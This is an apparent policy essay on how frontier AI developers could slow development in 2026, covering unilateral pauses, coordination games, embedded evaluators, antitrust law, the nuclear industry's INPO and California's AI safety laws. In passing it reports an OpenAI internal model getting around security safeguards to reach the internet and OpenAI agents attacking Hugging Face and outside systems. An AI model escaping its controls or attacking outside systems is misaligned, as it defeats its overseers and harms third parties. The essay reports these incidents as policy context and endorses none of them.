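OpenAI went first, delaying training of its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives this account and links to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The same month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman thought shifting focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it.

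Anthropic's delay came two months later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement that Anthropic was putting off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, adds that Anthropic will wait longer if the work is not finished. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including senior team leaders, from capabilities to safety.

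Even a company indifferent to the public's safety has to stop when a model breaks out of its controls, so OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence of its motives than Anthropic's, which nothing visible forced. But OpenAI's delay gives a rival more to check, because the rival can see what went wrong and look for the same fault.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. The chance of exposure does make a false signal riskier. Anthropic could provide better evidence by letting its embedded evaluators look at the original training schedule and report how the company used the computing power instead.

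The length of a delay is also a poor guide to its effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) cites a model by the AI Futures Project in which the six-week delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic also plans to experiment with a shorter delay, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. If Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of its research, then in the same model full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

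Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. A model that reaches customers six weeks late can lose a lot of sales even if research has slowed by only a few days. Anthropic's sincerity should be judged by the lost sales, but the effect on the danger depends on how much research has slowed.

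Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their essay later on the day of Anthropic's announcement. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They had presumably written most of it beforehand, so the essay is weak evidence that Anthropic's delay influenced them. It would be better evidence if a rival postponed a training run before anything had gone wrong.

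### Stopping alone

The signal that requires the greatest sacrifice from a developer is to stop while everyone else goes on. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* discusses "self-destruction", in which Magma, the paper's hypothetical developer, lets others overtake it. One reason Clymer gives for doing this is that the sacrifice would make Magma's advocacy more credible. Magma would also free up resources for safety and put less pressure on the companies in front. Clymer mentions that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt once called this "self-immolation", after the form of protest.

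Williams and Freund make a similar case about Anthropic's old commitment. They believe a pause would have credibly signalled that the company considered the risks serious, and could have spurred others to deal with the collective action problem.

Karnofsky replies that a pause would probably come at a time when it would persuade nobody. He calls this time the grey zone, when the company can no longer make a good case that its models are safe but can't yet convince most other people that they are dangerous. He thinks the zone may be very wide. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to its models because it could no longer show that the risk of them helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

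Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in the grey zone would look "deluded and over-alarmist". Some developers not far behind would treat the pause as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. Rivals who think they are about to win have little reason to accept one.

This last argument is a problem for Clymer, because a company that is already losing gives up much less by stopping than one with a good chance of winning. Even if its warning is insincere, it might want to leave the race with a better reputation. Self-destruction is therefore most convincing from a company near the front, but Clymer reserves it as a last resort for a company whose rivals will not coordinate. A company can also do this only once, and it has less influence afterwards.

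The disagreement between Karnofsky and GovAI's researchers depends largely on what the audience doubts. Suppose an official will support a slowdown if she thinks the danger is at least 40% likely to be real. She thinks a company's warning is equally likely to be sincere or a bluff, and a pause would convince her that it is sincere.

| Public evidence | Chance of danger if the warning is a bluff | Chance of danger if the warning is sincere | Her belief before a pause | Her belief after a pause |
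|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Fairly strong | 15% | 60% | 37.5% | 60% |

When the evidence is weak, the pause removes her doubt about the company's motives, but she still thinks the company is probably mistaken, so Karnofsky is right in this case. When the evidence is fairly strong, her remaining doubt is mostly about motives, so the pause persuades her to act, as Williams and Freund hope. If the evidence were overwhelming, she would act without the pause.

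Critics have questioned both Anthropic's motives and its account of the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A costly pause would answer much of the suspicion that his warning serves the company. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reports that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach". Someone who thinks Amodei exaggerates the danger might see a pause as more alarmism.

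Karnofsky wrote this in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The public evidence on loss of control and cyberattacks has since become much stronger, so a pause over those dangers would now look less like a false alarm. Amodei's October post also mentions "concerning results" from trials testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons. The grey zone has probably narrowed, but more for some dangers than for others.

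### How much a pause would have to achieve

Some critics think that a company with Anthropic's beliefs should already be behaving very differently. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing under his username, argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make this seem necessary. On this view, the sacrifices Anthropic has not made are also evidence of how credible its warnings are.

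A company can be frightened of powerful AI and still refuse to be the only one that stops building it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post gives an example in which things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, unless it persuaded others to slow down as well.

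The example can be taken a step further. Suppose that a coordinated slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and that a failed pause would leave the rivals in charge at 60%. With x as the chance that the pause leads to the slowdown, stopping is the better choice when

95x + 60(1 − x) > 80

so x has to be more than about 57%. If Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals, and offers 65% instead of 80%, a pause needs to succeed only about one time in seven. People who think Anthropic is much safer than its competitors should therefore want strong evidence that a pause would work, while people who see little difference should be willing to try one on thin odds. Anthropic is badly placed to judge this, because it has every reason to think well of its own safety work.

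A temporary pause would risk less, but even a short one may use up the company's whole lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. A single company could not send that signal for the whole country. If the negotiations failed, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

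Amodei considers stopping AI development in general infeasible and undesirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Karnofsky also accepts that a pause by one company could be right, depending on the evidence and the politics at the time. He has described such circumstances in a private document but doesn't want Anthropic to commit to them, because he doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance.

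If Anthropic kept the document private and one day paused, rivals could not tell whether it was following a considered plan or had run into commercial or technical trouble, so the pause would be a weaker signal. Anthropic could give the document to its embedded evaluators now, without promising to follow it. If a pause came, the evaluators could then confirm that the company had stopped for a reason it had written down beforehand.

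## Agreements among developers and the limits set by antitrust law

An agreement to slow down together is the most direct way to shrink D, the loss from delay in the inequality. Whether rivals will make and keep such an agreement depends on how each developer ranks four outcomes: everyone slows down, no one does, only that developer does, or only the others do.

### Three situations that look the same from outside

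In the tables below, two developers decide at the same time whether to slow down. Each cell lists what the outcome is worth to company A, then to company B. The scale is invented, and higher is better.

The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race. But each gains a point by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue. Promises don't help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep to the deal. The companies need a penalty of more than one point for breaking the agreement, and someone who can impose it.

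In an assurance game, a company prefers to slow down if it is sure enough that the other will too:

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Slowing down together is now the best outcome for both companies. But if A expects B to continue, A should continue too, so two companies that both want to slow down can still end up racing. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

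Talk can help here because a company that expects the other to keep its promise has no reason to break its own. But the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that in a game like this, even a company that plans to continue would like the other to slow down, since it then gets 3 instead of 2. It might therefore promise to slow down without meaning it. A way to check the promise would remove most of this doubt.

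In the third case, A has the same preferences as in the assurance game, but B thinks it can win and sees A's pause as an opportunity:

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

B continues whether or not A stops. It also prefers an open race to a joint slowdown, so it would reject even an agreement with perfect verification. If B talks about slowing down, it is only trying to get A to stop, and if A believes it, A gets a payoff of 0 instead of 2. Karnofsky expects some of the developers close behind the leader to behave like this. Such a rival will slow down only if something changes its payoffs, such as a law, a frightening accident or losing hope of winning.

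In all three games, two companies that don't trust each other will both continue, so outsiders can't tell which game the companies are in just from seeing them race. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is true in all three games.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, whose paper on cooperation describes the race to the bottom, list five factors that make a developer more likely to cooperate:

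- High trust: it is confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: it values the result of everyone cooperating more highly.
- Low exposure: it loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
- Low advantage: it gains less by continuing while the others cooperate.
- Shared downside: it expects a worse result if nobody cooperates.

The first factor is A's estimate of how likely B is to slow down, and each of the others corresponds to one of A's four numbers in the assurance game. Changing any one of those numbers by one point in the helpful direction lowers the confidence A needs from 67% to 50%. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, may have made a race look worse to everyone. A narrow lead raises the confidence A needs, because a company only weeks ahead has more to lose by slowing down alone.

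An agreement is harder to reach with more companies. Suppose five developers have the same payoffs, and any one that continues spoils the slowdown for the rest. If four of them are each 90% likely to slow down, independently of one another, the chance that all four do is 66%. That is just below the two-thirds chance the fifth needs to make slowing down worthwhile, so it should keep going even though it expects each rival to slow down.

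### From the employees' statement to the White House

The attempt to coordinate in 2026 began with staff. In July, employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI research but did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories included chief scientists or their equivalents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatures by 19 September.

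John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Players in an assurance game lack this knowledge, so the statement suited that game well. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

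OpenAI's leaders made their own appeal before Anthropic's chief executive did. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported it on 9 September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. He had thought little of the idea of a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, Amodei argues, an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

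1. Every frontier developer hosts embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step bound Anthropic, and it concerns inspection rather than speed. The second step is the one that would shrink D, but Amodei acknowledges that parts of it are legally difficult.

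Amodei's rivals responded warmly to his proposal within days, though they did not all endorse the same thing. Bloomberg reported that Altman backed pacing as a way to maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly. Karpf reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also responded favourably. The position of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less clear. A Google researcher who signed the July statement counted him among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down, but a company can want that ability without intending to use it.

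This kind of support doesn't specify how much a company would slow down, when it would start, or what it would do if one rival refused. A company in any of the three games could offer it. The opportunist in the third table would be especially glad to, since it benefits most when others slow down.

On 21 September OpenAI published a more detailed proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It asks for a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together, and for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) notes that the standards would cover recursive self-improvement. Common measurements would help any agreement, because two companies can't compare their pace if they measure it differently. But OpenAI was itself working towards self-improvement when it asked for these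 standards, since it lists building an automated AI researcher as part of its first goal.

Two days later Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, and he called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Judging by the headline, he went further than in his first response to Amodei, because he spoke about what OpenAI itself would do.

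The nearest thing to a joint agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

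The accord covers how companies control their models and has little to do with how fast they improve them. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". According to Basu, on the same day OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. The Times report is a good argument for including outside evaluators in the accord, because OpenAI's internal warnings had not been enough.

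### What the companies had done by December

| Developer | What its leaders had supported | Known steps by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three steps | Began work with embedded evaluators, put off pretraining by at least six weeks, signed the accord |
| OpenAI | Pacing and global standards | Delayed training of its most powerful models after an incident, signed the accord |
| Google | The ability to slow down | Signed the accord |
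| xAI | Amodei's proposal, in general terms | Signed the accord |
| Meta | The July statement, through its chief scientist | Signed the accord |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have held back any training, and neither did so under an agreement with a rival. None of these steps legally limits the speed of development, so no other company could stop OpenAI if it resumed training at full pace.

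The pattern fits an assurance game in which two companies have started to reassure each other. It also fits a less hopeful explanation, that OpenAI was fixing a fault and Anthropic was showing good faith before asking for a law. The companies' behaviour after Anthropic's delay ends in January should be more informative, especially if Anthropic extends the delay and a rival responds by delaying one of its own models.

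There has been a little progress on the third step too. Amodei welcomed the White House's move to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency, but it doesn't limit research. No Chinese developer signed the accord. An agreement among American companies gives a Chinese company close behind them the same opportunity that American rivals would get if one company paused alone.

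### How an embedded evaluator could check a promise

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. Anthropic's model reports already run to hundreds of pages, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He wants evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

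For a promise about speed, the check might go like this:

1. The company gives the evaluator a precise promise, for example that it will start no pretraining run above a certain size before 1 March.
2. The evaluator gets access to the records of what the company's computers are doing, to its training code and internal messages, and to staff who can speak in private.
3. The evaluator compares the records with the promise, and inspects a random sample of computing jobs to see whether they are what their labels claim.
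4. The evaluator announces whether the company kept its promise, without revealing how it builds its models.

Continuing access matters most for the third of these steps. If a company has promised to stop a certain kind of research but secretly continues it in 2% of its computing jobs, an evaluator who inspects 20 random jobs on a short visit has a 33% chance of finding at least one that breaks the promise. An evaluator who stays long enough to inspect 100 has an 87% chance. Both figures assume the evaluator would recognise the forbidden work, which a company could make difficult.

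METR's earlier work shows how far ordinary outside review falls short of this. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, along with other material. The reviewers still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and they said their methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. METR had also stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not claim to have audited anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. Embedded evaluators are meant to provide that kind of auditing and oversight.

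Anthropic appears to be the only developer that has given outside evaluators ongoing access, which Nolan (2026) describes as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The White House accord commits the other signatories to some use of outside evaluators, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. But a company can satisfy the accord with a yearly visit, and rivals can't learn from an investigation after an accident whether a promise is being kept now.

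Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic, and Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement. How much the lack of penalties matters depends on which game the companies are playing. In an assurance game, information is almost enough, because a company knows that if it is caught cheating, its rivals will speed up again and leave it worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company still gains by cheating at first, so exposure has to lead to a fine or the loss of customers or staff. Karpf's objection applies most strongly to the opportunist, which would not let the evaluators in.

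### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

American competition law strongly discourages the kind of agreement that would shrink D the most. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors on prices or output as illegal without asking whether they had good effects. Customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

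If five developers agreed not to train any model above a certain size for six months, their customers would get a weaker product for the same subscription price. A court could see the deal as a limit on output, or as an agreement not to compete on quality. The developers would answer that the delay makes the product safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978 from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a judge may consider how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition itself is good for the public.

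That case does not settle how courts would treat agreements among AI developers. A court might be more willing to allow a joint testing standard than a ban on bidding, particularly if customers could not otherwise judge which model is safe. But a company's lawyers have to consider triple damages, and they can't promise that a court will accept this distinction.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case looks difficult to win on public statements alone. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest an actual agreement, and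 competitors who separately reach the same opinion have not made one. But the suit makes it riskier for the leaders to discuss the details with each other, which they would have to do to turn their endorsements into a plan.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, but the companies still had no exemption when Amodei wrote his essay.

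Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for an antitrust waiver, according to the Associated Press. He and Amodei may both be right, because they seem to have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can share test results under existing law, but they would probably want a waiver before discussing how large each other's next training run should be.

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, replied that the companies are free to slow down. He is right about the law, which restricts agreements but lets any company decide for itself to delay a model. A company may even delay in the hope that rivals will follow, as long as it doesn't invite them to make a deal. This may be one reason Amodei stressed that Anthropic was acting unilaterally. But Sacks's answer doesn't help a company in an assurance game, because it will slow down only if it knows that the others will. A company can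 legally choose to slow down alone (the bottom-left or top-right cell of the table), but the companies want to slow down together (the top-left).

Others oppose a waiver because they suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse, though they think properly structured safety talks can go ahead. Caution is also justified even if the companies are sincere, because companies that meet to discuss how fast to train models will learn about each other's launch dates, costs and computing power, and could use that information to keep prices high.

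In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the answers of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving a gap. Guidance is easier to correct than a statute if companies abuse it. But it binds at most the agencies that issue it, so the chatbot subscribers could still sue. Guidance would therefore do more to encourage companies to share safety information than to protect them if they agreed to slow down.

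### Cooperation that carries less legal risk

| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about attacks, jailbreaks and incidents | Low | Makes mitigations cheaper, but a delay costs as much as before |
| Developing common tests | Low, if rivals can take part and no one has to use them | Lets companies compare each other's promises |
| Jointly asking the government for a law | Low | None until the law passes |
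| Letting an evaluator report whether each company kept its own promise | Moderate, depending on what the evaluator passes on | Builds the trust that an assurance game needs |
| Agreeing on a limit to training or a release date | High | Removes most of the cost of delay |

The legally safest forms of cooperation do the least about D, but they are still useful. Companies can already do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and dangerous capabilities. If one company finds a jailbreak that works on several models, it can warn the others through the Forum before attackers spread it. This doesn't reduce competition, and in 2014 American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat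 information was unlikely to cause legal problems. Companies still need to keep prices, launch dates and plans for future models out of these discussions.

Developers' best-established right is to ask for a law together. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors do not break antitrust law by campaigning together for legislation, even if that legislation would reduce competition. *Pacing the Frontier* is a request to the government, so it carries little antitrust risk. Once a law sets the pace, companies that obey it do not need an agreement with each other. Amodei's November proposals for legislation take this approach.

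Each company could make its own promise and let an evaluator check it. If METR worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, it could confirm that each company had kept to a delay it had announced independently. The legal risk is that the evaluator passes information between the companies, because courts can find a conspiracy among companies that never meet if they coordinate through a shared supplier or adviser. An evaluator that announces only whether each promise was kept would be much safer legally than one that tells OpenAI when Anthropic plans to start its next training run. The evaluator would also have to avoid suggesting what the companies should promise.

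This arrangement would probably work for two companies that both want to slow down. It would not bring in a third company that doesn't want to, and it could break down as soon as one company's promise expired.

### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry is the most encouraging example of companies policing each other. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

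INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who can spot poor practices that an outsider might miss. INPO rates each plant on a scale from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings but shares them among the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses the plant endangers. The industry's own insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets each company's premiums.

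Joseph Rees called his history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after the industry's belief that an accident at one plant could close them all. The public did not distinguish between one company's reactor and another's, and Congress might not either. A rule that Congress introduced in 1975 also requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance will cover. Well-run companies therefore have a financial reason to care about how the worst-run company operates.

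Unplanned automatic shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wasn't solely responsible for the improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. The commission also gave INPO's criticism more force. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, which helped to push out its top executives. For many years, Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had no comparable way to put pressure on a careless member.

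An AI version of INPO could copy the inspections fairly easily. Engineers from Google and Anthropic would probably find faults in OpenAI's sandboxes that OpenAI's own staff had missed. But they would also learn how OpenAI trains its models. Nuclear operators in 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate regions, often as the only supplier, so they lost no customers by showing another company how they ran a reactor. AI developers might need to use independent inspectors for the most sensitive parts, and rivals' staff only for things like security and incident response.

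So far, AI developers have also been less affected by one another's accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no government stopped Anthropic or Google from training models. A developer has a strong reason to pay for inspections of a rival if it expects the rival's accident to shut down the whole industry, but little reason if it expects the accident to bring it new customers.

A shared bill for accidents could create some of that interest before a catastrophe happens. The company in the invented example was $100 million short of adopting a mitigation that cut the risk of an accident by one percentage point. If four rivals each had to pay $2 billion after an accident, the mitigation would be worth $20 million to each of them, or $80 million together. They would have good reason to demand an inspection and to help pay for what it recommended. That would still leave a gap of $20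 million, so they might also need the insurer to charge a careless company more. Nuclear operators could not opt out of their shared bill, because Congress had made it a condition of running a reactor.

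## Laws that bind every developer

A law can motivate even an AI developer that doesn't want to cooperate. It adds P, the penalty for leaving out a mitigation, and removes D if it delays every competitor equally.

In the invented example, the company breaks even if its competitors delay too, so even a very small fine would persuade it to obey. But if one competitor is outside the law's reach and would take a quarter of the $100 million in business that the delay puts at stake, the company loses $25 million by obeying. It will then obey only if it expects disobeying to cost more than that. A fine of $100 million would be enough if the company thought its chance of paying it was greater than one in four.

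A law that covers every developer can therefore work with small fines, but one with gaps needs large fines. California's law, the first in the United States to deal with catastrophic risks from AI, has both gaps and small fines.

### How a developer can influence a law

The easiest way for a developer to support laws that bind all developers is to testify in favour of them. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that didn't require a licence. A company gives up very little by supporting regulation in general, so its response to a specific bill is better evidence of what it wants.

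A developer can also comment on a bill while legislators are still changing it, endorse a finished bill, or write its own and take it to Congress. Anthropic has done all three. A developer can fund election campaigns, and it can adopt a practice before the law requires it, which makes it harder for other companies to tell legislators that the practice is impossible.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It required the developer of a very large model to write a safety plan, to be able to shut the model down, and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. According to the California Legislature's summary, the developer also had to hire an outside firm to audit it every year from 2026 and give the attorney general the unredacted report on request.

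In July 2024 Anthropic asked for large changes to the bill. It wanted the state to act when a company had caused harm or was about to, instead of enforcing precautions in advance, and it opposed creating a state agency to oversee developers. In August legislators dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but stopped short of endorsing it.

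Elon Musk supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it after the amendments. OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules. Meta feared that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

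Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto. It requires companies to disclose much more but forbids very little.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
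| Precautions | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Whatever the company's own framework promises |
| A model with an unreasonable risk | No release | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days before the final vote. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got a small part of this, because the law lets the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Google and Meta mostly let their trade associations oppose the bill, and Meta called the law a positive step once Newsom had signed it. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's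 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The changes included removing a requirement for outside audits from 2030.

A large developer with no interest in safety now has to do the following:

- It must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and update it within 30 days of any material change.
- It must send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, as the National Law Review explains.
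- It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It must give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, and must not punish them for using it.
- It must follow its own framework. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, breaking a promise in the framework is a violation in itself, though only the attorney general can sue.

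The last duty makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 also doesn't cover developers that reach the frontier with less computing power than its threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, and V3 came close to the best American models in December 2024.

### Do legislators copy what companies already do?

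One of Karnofsky's arguments for safety frameworks in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that governments can more easily require what companies already do. He hoped voluntary policies would set the minimum for regulation if politicians cared a lot about AI risk. If they didn't, the policies might be the best protection available.

The order of events in California fits Karnofsky's claim. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers with a published framework. By the time SB 53 passed, 12 companies had one. In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic made nearly the same argument as Karnofsky, that the bill would write into law what it and its main rivals already did, and that without a law competition would tempt them to stop. But SB 53 also required much less than SB 1047, which would have made it easier to pass anyway.

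New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. Starting in January 2027, the law requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up a new state office. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version.

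Europe is weaker evidence for Karnofsky's argument. Negotiators settled the AI Act's main duties for the most capable models in December 2023, when Anthropic's framework was three months old, so they can't have relied much on the companies' experience. The companies' frameworks had more influence on the code of practice of July 2025, which spells out how to meet those duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but the AI Act still applies to Meta. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

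SB 53 goes beyond common practice in requiring every large developer to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting violations. When Stelling and her colleagues scored Anthropic's rivals in 2025, few had a strong protected channel for such reports. So legislators can require a practice that only a few companies follow, at least when it is cheap.

Legislators have been much less willing to require expensive measures. The ban on releasing dangerous models, the yearly audits and the large fines were all dropped. Companies may have persuaded legislators that these measures were untested, or may simply have lobbied hardest against what would cost them most. Either way, a developer that wants the law to require more should first do more itself. A developer that does less weakens the case for such laws. Until February 2026, for example, a legislator who wanted to require companies to pause when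 their safeguards weren't ready could have cited Anthropic's policy.

### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

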